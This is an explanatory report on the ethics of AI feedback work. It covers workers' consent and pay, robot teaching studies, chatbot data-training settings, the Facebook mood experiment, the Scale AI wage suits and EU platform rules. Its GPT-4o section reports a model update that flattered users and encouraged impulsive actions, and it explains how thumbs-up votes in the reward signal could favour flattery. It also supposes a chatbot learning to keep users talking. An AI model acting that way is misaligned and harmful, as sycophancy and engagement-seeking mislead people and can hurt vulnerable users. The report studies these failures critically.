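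US law only partly protects workers who talk about their work. Under federal labour law, employees can generally discuss working conditions with each other, but independent contractors don't have that right. A federal trade-secrets law lets people disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law, but it has no similar exception for disclosures to therapists or family.

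Companies could solve much of this by adding a sentence to the agreement that lets workers tell relatives, doctors and therapists what kind of material they see and how it affects them. A worker can say "I read descriptions of child abuse all day" without identifying the client or the model.

Researchers run into the same secrecy. Company policy prevented some of Qian and colleagues' participants from describing their tasks, so the researchers used four examples based on earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues did not ask survey respondents where they worked, and reminded them not to reveal it. This protected the respondents, but nobody can use the survey to tell good employers from bad ones.

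### Is research consent the wrong standard for a job?

An employer could fairly object that no job offers withdrawal without penalty, since people who stop working stop earning. Most employees also do some things they would rather not. If this made consent invalid, even paying people to rank recipes would be unethical. On this view, feedback workers need decent conditions and enforceable labour rights, and consent forms borrowed from medical research distract from those needs.

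The objection is right about labour rights, but it overstates what the research standard requires. Under the Common Rule, people who withdraw must not lose benefits "to which the subject is otherwise entitled", which wouldn't ordinarily include pay for work they haven't done. Platforms could let crowdworkers stop halfway, pay them for the items they completed, and leave their rating and access to other tasks unchanged, while still operating as businesses. Those workers would be in much the same position as research participants who leave early with partial payment.

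Hazardous jobs also come with a duty to inform workers, even though those workers can't stop work and keep full pay. US employers whose staff work with hazardous chemicals must explain the dangers and train staff when they start and whenever a new kind of hazard appears. For feedback work, the equivalent would be a specific description, some practice with milder examples and a fresh warning whenever the material changes, which can happen partway through a project. According to Sama, OpenAI mentioned illegal categories of images only after work on its image project had begun.

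Workplace safety law limits exposure to many chemicals, and workers can't waive those limits by consenting to more. Nobody knows enough to set such a limit for disturbing text or images, and workplace safety law mostly doesn't cover independent contractors anyway. Contractors therefore have to rely more on their own consent for protection than employees do, although they are often in a worse position to refuse.

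### Fair compensation or undue inducement?

Several workers in Qian and colleagues' study wanted more money for disturbing tasks. One was earning $12.50 an hour, and some suggested $30 to $50. Some designers were willing to pay extra, but one feared that a higher rate would lead people sensitive to such content to accept the tasks "without even looking back". The Belmont commissioners had the same worry about excessive rewards.

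This concern looks premature given the sums under discussion. One designer proposed that platforms charge clients 2% to 5% more for such tasks. If the platform passed the whole increase on to workers, someone earning $12.50 an hour would gain between 25 and 63 cents an hour, which is unlikely to overwhelm anyone's judgment. The Kenyan data workers surveyed by Wilson and colleagues did not earn noticeably more for seeing graphic content.

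Larger premiums raise a more serious question, but lower pay is a poor answer. Cutting the rate for a task that is too dangerous doesn't make it safer, and it leaves the task to the people with the fewest alternatives. If the risk is acceptable, it is hard to see why workers should take it for low pay. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for economically disadvantaged participants, but that provision does not call for paying them less.

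High pay is most worrying where the risk differs a lot between people, because it gives someone with a history of trauma a reason to hide it during screening. A company could reduce that incentive by offering other work at a similar rate to people it screens out. Another designer suggested not advertising the higher rate, so that workers would pay attention to the warning first. But any reasonable person would want to know the pay before accepting a job, so leaving it out would make their consent less informed.

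The platform executive's better idea was to let workers choose between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay. Workers who took the harmful question would earn their premium partly as free time, and wouldn't need long hours of exposure to make the work worthwhile. The scheme requires enough harmless tasks, which a platform may not have. Sama had some, but they didn't carry the bonus for explicit material. Raising the basic salary would have made it easier for labellers to refuse that material, whereas abolishing the bonus would only have made them poorer.

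## What protects people whose ordinary use or teaching trains an AI system?

People who teach a robot in a university laboratory are usually research participants. They normally consent beforehand, and an ethics board has often approved the study. People whose conversations help train a chatbot mostly rely on its data settings and any rights they have under privacy law. The settings limit what the company does with their data, but don't stop the company from testing new versions of the chatbot on them.

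### Teaching a robot by correcting it

A robot can learn a task by copying recorded demonstrations. But a small mistake may put it in a position that nobody demonstrated, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Suppose it copies the demonstrator wrongly once in every 1,000 steps. Over a 100-step task, it would average 0.1 errors if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, but because they do, the worst case is about 10. In general, the worst case grows with the square of the number of steps.

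Interactive training reduces this problem by having a person watch the robot attempt the task and take over when something goes wrong. The software stores each correction with the situation that prompted it, retrains on these records, and lets the robot try again. The person therefore has to be there while the robot is still bad at the task.

*MILE* (2025) describes a study at the University of Southern California in which ten people went through this loop. They practised with the controls and watched three attempts by the robot to see what it could already do. In the first experiment, they then supervised five attempts and could take over at any time. The researchers retrained the robot on those five attempts and showed participants the result. The university's IRB had approved the study.

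*MILE* also models when and how people intervene, which yields information about them as well as the task. The participants would probably count as human subjects even under the narrow reading of the Common Rule that Kaushik and colleagues favour.

Robots can also influence how people teach. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) examined how a robot's requests changed people's teaching. The 26 participants first gave ten demonstrations that they thought would help most, and later another ten that the robot requested as it learned. The researchers obtained informed consent before the study began.

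### Risks of live learning

The most obvious risk is physical. A partly trained robot is harder to predict than one that follows a fixed program, and the people supervising it may be beginners. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), participants rated their experience of controlling a robot arm at an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. They signed consent forms, practised with a handheld controller and were paid for the two-hour session. A controller lets people keep their distance from the arm, but in other studies they push the arm itself. In those studies, a speed limit and an emergency stop protect them better than a consent form can.

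Correcting a robot's same mistake repeatedly can be frustrating, especially for someone who believes the robot is learning. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), researchers told 60 people that a robot arm was learning from their corrections in real time and that they would earn a bonus for each successful trial. But the robot followed a preset path, so no correction could improve its next attempt. The researchers wanted participants to try as hard as real teachers would.

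An IRB had approved the deception. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards and paid everyone the maximum bonus. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports the same arrangements for 120 participants, who made 3,585 corrections by pushing the robot's arm. Paying the full bonus removed the financial harm, but participants still put effort into correcting a robot that wasn't learning from them.

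In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is automatic. The deception can make the study more intrusive, because people may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger. Revealing the operator afterwards does not undo the intrusion, so researchers should at least offer to delete the recordings.

Consent can also go out of date as the system changes. *SymBridge* (2025) reports a study in which one group of people interacted with a virtual robot and rated it. The researchers retrained the robot on these interactions and ratings, and a second group followed the same instructions with the new version. Little could go wrong in this simulation, but a chatbot that adapts to one person for weeks might learn to keep that person talking, a change that a consent form signed on the first day could not have described. Researchers could state in advance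 what the system may change about itself, and ask participants for consent again after each major update.

### What the main chatbots collect by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 policy documents from six US companies and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Microsoft released a new version of its Copilot app in August 2026. The company now says it doesn't use people's prompts, responses or files in that app to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products.

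The table below covers personal accounts. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, an FAQ page from Grok's developer xAI (2025), and Meta's statement on training data.

| Chatbot | Training on chats by default? | How to refuse | What the company may use anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Conversations the user rates, and sessions in a programme for sensitive work called Daybreak |
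| Claude | Yes | Turn off the model-training setting | Conversations the user rates or that safety filters flag |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats |
| Grok (May 2025) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model" | Feedback and, in some regions, chats by people who haven't signed in |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route in the policies King and colleagues studied | Not applicable |
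| Copilot (new app) | No, for foundation models | Not needed | Not applicable |

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok also offer temporary or private chats that the companies don't use for training, apart from exceptions such as feedback.

Anthropic would probably dispute the "Yes" for Claude, since it describes training as something users choose to allow. Before the autumn of 2025, it trained on chats only if people had opted in. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) required existing users to choose a setting by October 8 to keep using Claude. TechCrunch reported that the switch in the pop-up was already set to "on". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) therefore recorded the change as a move to opt-out. Requiring a response is more than most companies do, but someone who clicked "accept" without reading would have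 agreed to training. Agreeing also lets Anthropic keep chats for five years instead of 30 days.

The exception for feedback may be the one users least expect. Someone who has turned training off and then clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer may be submitting the whole conversation for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* discloses this, but few people will read that help page before clicking. Choosing between two answers presumably counts as feedback too. The people with the most reason to complain about an answer may have been discussing something painful, and by complaining they give up the privacy they asked for. Companies could fix this with a button that reports only the answer.

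Annotators also review some chats. Google's reviewers, including staff of outside contractors, judge Gemini's answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before contractors see them, but people can reveal who they are in what they write. King and colleagues cite a news investigation in which contract workers reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details, and reporters identified at least one user.

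Google advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Someone who wants help with an illness or a divorce would find that advice hard to follow. They can turn off Keep Activity, but then they lose access to some connected apps, and reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons. Business customers get better terms. For example, OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default, while consumers must ask for it.

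In Europe, Google's legal basis for using ordinary chats to improve its models is "legitimate interests", a ground in data protection law that lets a company process data without consent if its interests outweigh the intrusion. Google therefore isn't claiming that users gave informed consent to this use, though they may have a right to object. It does rely on consent for a few features, including the use of voice recordings to improve its services.

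### Why people can't easily take their data back

If Claude users turn training off, Anthropic excludes both their new and stored chats from future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, users' data stays in models already trained and in any training already under way.

The reason is partly technical. Training makes many small changes to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In simplified form, each step is

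$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the weights before the step, $\ell_t$ measures how badly the model does on the current examples, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Every change depends on the weights that earlier changes produced. If the developer subtracted one person's contribution at the end, all the later steps would still reflect it. A thumbs-up vote can be even harder to trace, because it may first shape a reward model, which then scores a huge number of answers to other people's questions.

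Retraining without the data would remove its influence completely, but doing that for each request would be prohibitively expensive. A developer can divide the data among several smaller models so that only one needs retraining, but this usually reduces quality. Other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model to behave as if it had been trained without the data, but it is hard to verify that none of the data's influence remains.

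Measures that protect privacy can also make it harder for people to withdraw their data. If a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history, because it has disconnected the chat from the user's account.

Regulators can require companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms built with it. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies do this, though none was a large chatbot developer. Research ethics rules would not guarantee full withdrawal either, since US guidance generally lets researchers keep the data they collected before a participant left. But a researcher would have to ask people before collecting their data, while a chatbot user may not discover the setting that controls training until a year later.

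### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Settings for training data don't protect users from being experimented on. In the best-known case, Facebook ran a study on 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. It left some posts with positive words out of some users' news feeds, and some posts with negative words out of others', to see whether this changed the mood of what people wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock.

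The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The researchers measured only words, so they couldn't tell whether anyone who was already depressed got worse.

In *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik describes two main objections to the Facebook experiment, that participants had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. The published paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Forbes later reported that Facebook had not added "research" to the uses listed in that policy until four months after the experiment. Even with that word, the policy would not have told people the study's purpose or let them refuse to take part and keep their accounts.

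Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose IRB decided that the study didn't need its review. It reasoned that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not data on individual users. This resembles the first loophole that Kaushik and colleagues found, in which one team deals with the people and another does the science. The reasoning is weaker here because, according to the paper, all three authors designed the research. A university that helps plan an experiment should have to review it, even if someone else runs it.

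PNAS, which published the study, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). The editors noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. They were still concerned that the company may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

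Users' votes were part of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, if a flattering answer scored one point less than an honest one on the main signal but two points more on users' votes, training would favour flattery once the votes had more than half the weight of the main signal. The real weights aren't public, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the votes.

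OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares results from people given different versions of a product. These users seemed to like it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of the favourable results. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The rollback itself took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

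A user who had turned training off would still have received the sycophantic model, because other people's votes helped shape it. The people who voted could at most agree to the use of their own data, and couldn't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. Most of them probably thought they were just rating an answer.

### Does a product test need consent?

Companies change their products constantly, and users don't expect to sign a consent form each time. If a company may give a new model to everyone at once, it seems odd to object when it first tries the model on 1% of users and compares the results. A small test exposes fewer people and makes harm easier to notice. Most of the people affected by the GPT-4o update got it after the test, when OpenAI released it to everyone. A test that measured flattery and bad advice, as well as whether people liked the answers, might have prevented that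 release.

But the reasons for asking consent don't depend on who runs the experiment. If an altered news feed worsens someone's mood, they are no better off because a company ran the experiment instead of a university. Knowing that the company's purpose was "product improvement" doesn't help much in judging the risk to users. Some tests are also much more like ordinary product changes than others. Facebook set out to learn whether it could change people's emotions, not to choose between two designs that it might reasonably have given to everyone.

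Still, the research rules don't require consent for every experiment. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, and meets a few other conditions. Facebook's study might have qualified, perhaps with a notice to participants afterwards, but no independent person had the power to reject it.

The safeguards on a test should therefore depend on its likely effect on users. Companies can test the colour of a button without asking anyone. But if a test changes how a chatbot responds to someone who says they want to die, people outside the product team should review it first, and the test should stop automatically if the answers become more dangerous, even if many users like them.

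Some tests can also rely on volunteers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model before launch. Enthusiasts aren't typical users, so this won't catch everything, but it would let people who have agreed to the risk find some of the worst faults first. Simulated users could find other faults without exposing anyone. Anthropic already treats some research separately, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a new description of the data it collects from people who choose to join its studies, surveys or interviews. A live test can affect people more than a survey does, so it would make sense to tell the people in it at least as much.

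### Children and people in distress

Federal research rules normally require a parent's permission for a study on a child, along with the agreement of any child old enough to give it. Chatbot companies have a mixture of policies:

- Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, and since July 2026 its privacy policy has covered checks on age and identity.
- In Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), the company promised to train only on data from people who say they are 18 or older.
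- Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, when King and colleagues studied its policies in 2025.
- OpenAI lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's account if it is linked to theirs.
- xAI required parental permission for users aged 13 to 17, as of May 2025.

Most of these protections depend on children giving their real age. When accounts are linked, the parent makes the decision, even though the teenager may be writing about that parent. A teenager with an unlinked account decides alone. Leaving all minors' chats out of training would be simpler and safer. Developers might then know less about how teenagers talk to chatbots, but they could learn that from studies that both parent and child have agreed to join. They would also have to keep minors out of risky live tests, since a teenager whose chats are excluded from training can still receive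 an experimental model.

Companies can't easily exclude distressed users in advance, because they usually learn of the distress only from the conversation. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A person in crisis is unlikely to check the data settings first. They may also reward the most comforting answer, even when it is bad for them.

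Opting out may not fully protect these users either. If Anthropic's safety filters flag a conversation, the company may use it to train its safety models even if the user has opted out, and a conversation about suicide could plausibly be flagged. There is a good reason for this, since a chatbot that never learned from such conversations could respond badly to the next person in crisis. But a company could use these records only for safety work, limit who reads them, and switch the user to a well-tested version of the model as soon as signs of a crisis appear. For general training, it could pay clinicians to write examples, or ask people for permission once they have recovered. Those examples would miss some of what people write in a crisis, which is a real drawback, but people could choose whether their own conversations were used for general training.

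## How are feedback workers paid, employed and monitored?

Some feedback workers earn less than $2 an hour, as many of Sama's labellers in Kenya did, while the biomedical annotators hired by Kwok and colleagues earned $50 an hour. Many feedback workers also work unpaid hours. Their legal protection depends largely on whether they count as employees, and the companies that hire them often say they do not.

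### What the work pays

Official wage statistics don't usually separate feedback work from other jobs, so most figures come from surveys, interviews and lawsuits. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked 160 data workers in the United States about their pay in 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews across four continents, mostly with people who train language models for Scale AI's platform Outlier or its competitors.

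| Workers | Hourly pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US full-time employees | $21.00 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey |
| US independent contractors | $20.50 (median) | Same survey |
| US part-time employees | $14.60 (median) | Same survey |
| Outlier, UK | $15 (starting rate) | One worker, AlgorithmWatch |
| Outlier, Germany | $7, counting unpaid time | One worker's estimate, AlgorithmWatch |
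| Outlier, US | Under $5, counting unpaid time | One worker's estimate, AlgorithmWatch |
| Outlier, Portugal | About $4, counting unpaid time | One worker's estimate, AlgorithmWatch |

The last three figures are below the legal minimum wage in the worker's country. Each is one person's guess. The figures also include unpaid hours, so they can't be compared directly with the survey medians.

There is less evidence from poorer countries. SOMO cites reporting from 2025 in which people in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars said they earned less than the legal minimum. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a letter in which US legislators gave the median pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk as $1.77 an hour, but that estimate is old. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AFP that data labellers are generally aged 18 to 30 and earn little for their level of education.

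Specialists are paid more. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), Scale has gradually brought in better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. But a degree doesn't guarantee expert work or pay. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited biologists as experts but given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

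### How an advertised rate shrinks

AlgorithmWatch describes John, a man in Brighton who started training chatbots for Outlier in December 2024. The starting rate of $15 an hour was a few cents above the UK minimum wage. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. The first two rows below use his figures. The other two are hypothetical and show what would happen if he also spent six hours waiting for tasks and the platform rejected work that took him four hours.

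| | Paid hours | Total hours | Earnings | Real hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work only | 36 | 36 | $540 | $15.00 |
| With 12 hours of unpaid training | 36 | 48 | $540 | $11.25 |
| With 6 hours of unpaid waiting | 36 | 54 | $540 | $10.00 |
| With 4 hours of work rejected | 32 | 54 | $480 | $8.89 |

Training time alone brought John's hourly pay below the minimum wage. His real rate was probably a little under $11.25, because Outlier also paid him less for overtime. Six hours of waiting over three months is a modest assumption, at only about half an hour a week. In the US survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

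AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a $15 hourly rate comes to about $9.80 per hour worked.

Time limits reduce pay further. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that if a task overran, they could abandon it or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, they earned nothing if the extra time ran out before they finished. A Telus worker in the US survey described getting five minutes' pay to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long.

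A former Outlier worker described a similar rule for red-teaming, under which people who couldn't make a model misbehave within two hours earned nothing. This is a bad way to pay red-teamers, because someone who becomes distressed after 90 minutes must carry on or lose the whole payment. It also leaves people unpaid when they show that a model resists attack, which is useful information for the developer.

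Workers can also lose money they have already earned. One person in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had worked for Outlier about five hours a day for three days and earned $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended their account for a breach of policy and paid them nothing. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about allegations of wage theft, and the company replied but did not answer the specific questions. A Scale spokesperson said in Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* that the company's teams work hard to ensure fair pay and that feedback from workers is "overwhelmingly positive".

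### The union survey of US data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, produced the US survey with TechEquity and its parent union, the Communications Workers of America. In the press release for the study, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the union also calls on data workers to join its campaign. It therefore has an interest in showing that conditions are bad.

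Its researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and sent it through worker networks between April and July 2025. They interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents for about an hour each. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages don't reliably describe the whole industry. But the complaints aren't limited to one employer, because the respondents worked for 28 vendors.

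The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Twenty-two per cent had been homeless at some point because they couldn't afford housing. The survey can't show that data work caused this hardship. The median respondent had been in the job for only a year, and some may have taken it because they were already poor.

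Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. Another 22% had access to therapy by phone or video, 11% had paid "wellness time", and 1% had a cap on time spent on sensitive content.

Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for such content. Most workers said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would be fired if they didn't sign. One worker with complex PTSD kept quiet about the effects of the material for fear of losing the job. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying worried that opting out would leave no tasks to do. Such fears may be why more respondents wanted paid wellness time (63%) than a right to opt out (35%), though many could already opt out.

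Some of the survey's figures are inconsistent. The share of respondents who are independent contractors is given as 23% in one place and 19% in another. The share who worry about money is given as 86%, but the two parts of that figure add up to 89%. These discrepancies are too small to change the main findings.

### When is a contractor really an employee?

Misclassification means treating a worker as an independent contractor when the law would count them as an employee. It saves a company money because contractors lack most of the protections employees have.

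California makes it comparatively hard to classify someone as a contractor. Its "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these points, as King & Siegel explain:

- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** The worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

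If a company fails any one of these points, the worker is an employee. Scale would have trouble meeting the second, because it sells labelled data and the workers do the labelling. The third would be hard to prove for a student who works on Outlier between lectures and has no other clients.

Federal wage law has no such presumption. Courts weigh several factors, such as how much control the company has and whether workers can increase their profit through their own decisions. The same annotator could therefore be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law.

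### The wage suits against Scale AI

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleges that Scale promised workers $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused payment when they exceeded its time limits. His lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, say in *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers* that software recorded workers' time and every keystroke, and that Scale expected them to train without pay.

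The alleged time pressure could also affect model safety. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports McKinney's claim that workers had too little time to write good answers to questions about self-harm and violence. If so, models may have been trained on hurried answers to people in crisis.

Two more wage suits followed. In January 2025 another former worker claimed that she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five. In May, Chloe Agape sued over unpaid time and missed breaks. Gazetteer SF reports that Agape started as a contractor, then became an hourly employee and later a salaried one, and says she did similar work throughout. If so, her case shows that a worker's employment status may have little to do with the task.

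Agape filed her suit on May 9, 2025, the same day the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into possible breaches of federal wage law by Scale. Babu (2025), in *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*, reported only that the department had closed the case, which doesn't establish whether Scale complied with the law.

Scale has since agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the California wage claims, according to King & Siegel. The settlement covers people who worked as contributors for Scale or its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Scale denies liability.

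The latest order King & Siegel describe is the San Francisco Superior Court's preliminary approval of the settlement, which still needed final approval. These details come from a blog the firm uses to attract clients with similar claims, so a court record would be better evidence.

A settlement sets no precedent, so other companies can still argue that their annotators are contractors. Individual workers may also get little from it. If 10,000 people shared the fund equally, each would get $1,250 before legal fees.

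Recent settlements in other industries show what else workers can get. Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit* describes a much larger payment for drivers. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* describes a gig staffing company that agreed to pay far less than Lyft but also to treat all its California workers as employees. King & Siegel mention no such change at Scale, though it could be worth more than a single payment to people still doing the work.

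### Why status affects health cover and safety

Most working-age Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer. Federal law requires large employers to offer insurance to staff who average at least 30 hours a week, or risk a penalty. The rule doesn't cover contractors or most part-timers, so a contractor who needs therapy because of the work may have to pay for it, or for the insurance that covers it. The median respondent in the union survey worked 29 paid hours a week, but the survey doesn't show that vendors chose the hours to stay under the threshold.

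Federal workplace safety law also protects employees, but it would give even them limited help with disturbing material. Employers' general duty under the law concerns hazards likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", which covers a collapsing scaffold more clearly than the psychological effects of watching a video of an execution. The federal safety agency also does not inspect employees' home offices, where many data workers work.

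Workers' compensation may be more useful. In California, employees can claim for a psychiatric injury and, unlike the *Schuster* plaintiffs, don't have to prove negligence. But they usually need six months with the employer and proof that work was the main cause, which would be difficult for an annotator who was already depressed. Employee status would give feedback workers a route to compensation for psychological harm, but legislators would have to do more to prevent the harm.

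### Is flexibility worth the price?

Scale's usual defence, which Eastern Eye also reports, is that the work is flexible, and many workers do value the flexibility. In the union survey, 34% of respondents had a disability. One respondent had left an on-campus job after catching COVID three times, with worse long-term symptoms each time. Another worked while her daughter played and napped, because she couldn't afford childcare.

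The work can also pay better than local alternatives. One AI trainer for the outsourcing firm Mindy Support told AlgorithmWatch that the hourly pay was above their country's minimum wage. But there was too little work to live on.

In practice, workers often can't choose their hours. A Portuguese worker received emails at about 1 a.m. announcing new tasks on Outlier, but the tasks were gone by morning. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, described leaving computers on at night and starting at 3 a.m. when good jobs appeared. Workers can stay offline at those hours, but they may then earn very little.

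Contractors in the union survey had a much higher median wage than part-time employees, but extra costs offset some of that advantage. Contractors pay the employer's share of social security and Medicare taxes as well as their own, which adds about $1.30 an hour to their costs at a wage of $20.50. In the survey, 56% of contractors were not paid for training, compared with a quarter of employees.

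Flexible hours don't require contractor status. About four fifths of the survey's respondents were employees, and they also worked remotely, often on schedules they set themselves. A platform could pay the minimum wage for training and assigned waiting time and still let people choose their shifts. This would cost the platform money, and it might respond by hiring fewer people or limiting sign-ins. Some workers might prefer the present arrangement to having no work, but that is a much narrower objection than saying employment would end flexibility.

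How feedback work compares with the alternatives probably varies a lot from person to person. The surveys and interviews don't make a fair comparison, which would count all the hours people spend on the platform and estimate what the same people could earn elsewhere, given their health and family responsibilities.

### Monitoring and the noyb complaints

Remote employers often monitor staff to check their hours. Outlier uses a timer from the software company Hubstaff, and AlgorithmWatch says workers pause it even to go to the toilet. Workers told Eastern Eye that monitoring tools could also take screenshots. A source said the purpose was to pay workers accurately, not to watch them continuously.

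On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, each for an individual Outlier worker. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the platform has more than 900,000 freelance workers. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, sets out the three main allegations:

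- Advertising and analytics trackers, including ones from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, followed people while they worked.
- Workers had to pass repeated biometric identity checks, run by the verification company Persona.
- Scale never answered workers' requests for copies of their own data.

No regulator had ruled on these allegations when Rijo wrote on October 28. Scale called them unfounded and inaccurate, and said it discloses Outlier's practices to workers and requires their consent.

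Even if that is true, the consent may not be valid. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, so people must be able to refuse without suffering for it. European data protection authorities say employees can rarely consent freely to monitoring by their employer, because they may fear the consequences of saying no. Outlier's workers are formally freelancers, but the same reasoning could apply to anyone who would lose their income by refusing a face scan. A company can process some data without consent, but it must then justify the processing on another ground, such as needing the data to carry out a contract.

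Identity checks are probably the practice Scale can best defend. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, and a client who pays for a native speaker's judgment doesn't want someone else using that speaker's account. But biometric identification needs explicit consent or another narrow legal ground, and workers would have a more genuine choice if they could prove their identity another way.

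The advertising trackers are much harder to justify. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb. This kind of sharing may be common in workplace software. Researchers at Northeastern University found that monitoring products shared workers' email addresses with up to six outside companies, including Microsoft and Facebook. Their study wasn't about Outlier, so it doesn't support noyb's specific claims.

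### What the EU Platform Work Directive changes

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so it could benefit Outlier's workers in Vienna but not Sama's in Nairobi.

Like California's ABC test, the directive creates a presumption of employment that the platform has to disprove. But the directive's presumption applies only once facts point to control and direction by the platform, and each country's law defines which facts count. In California, the worker doesn't have to show control first. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, the directive's presumption covers only work from that date, so workers can't use it to claim unpaid wages from before then.

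The directive's rules on software that manages workers may make a bigger difference, because many of them protect genuine freelancers too:

- A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.
- The platform must give written reasons for suspending someone or refusing payment, and review the decision if the worker asks.
- Automated systems may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, or about their private conversations.
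- Platforms must give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives.

Many of the American workers in the union survey would have welcomed the first two rules. Employers had suspended 31% of those surveyed at some point, and 88% of the suspended workers weren't paid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager intervened, and suspected that an automated flag was the only reason for the suspension.

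The directive's ban on processing psychological data appears to rule out even software that notices when an annotator is becoming distressed and offers a break. The restriction is reasonable because the same software could identify workers who are likely to quit or complain. European platforms would have to rely on human support and fixed limits on exposure instead.

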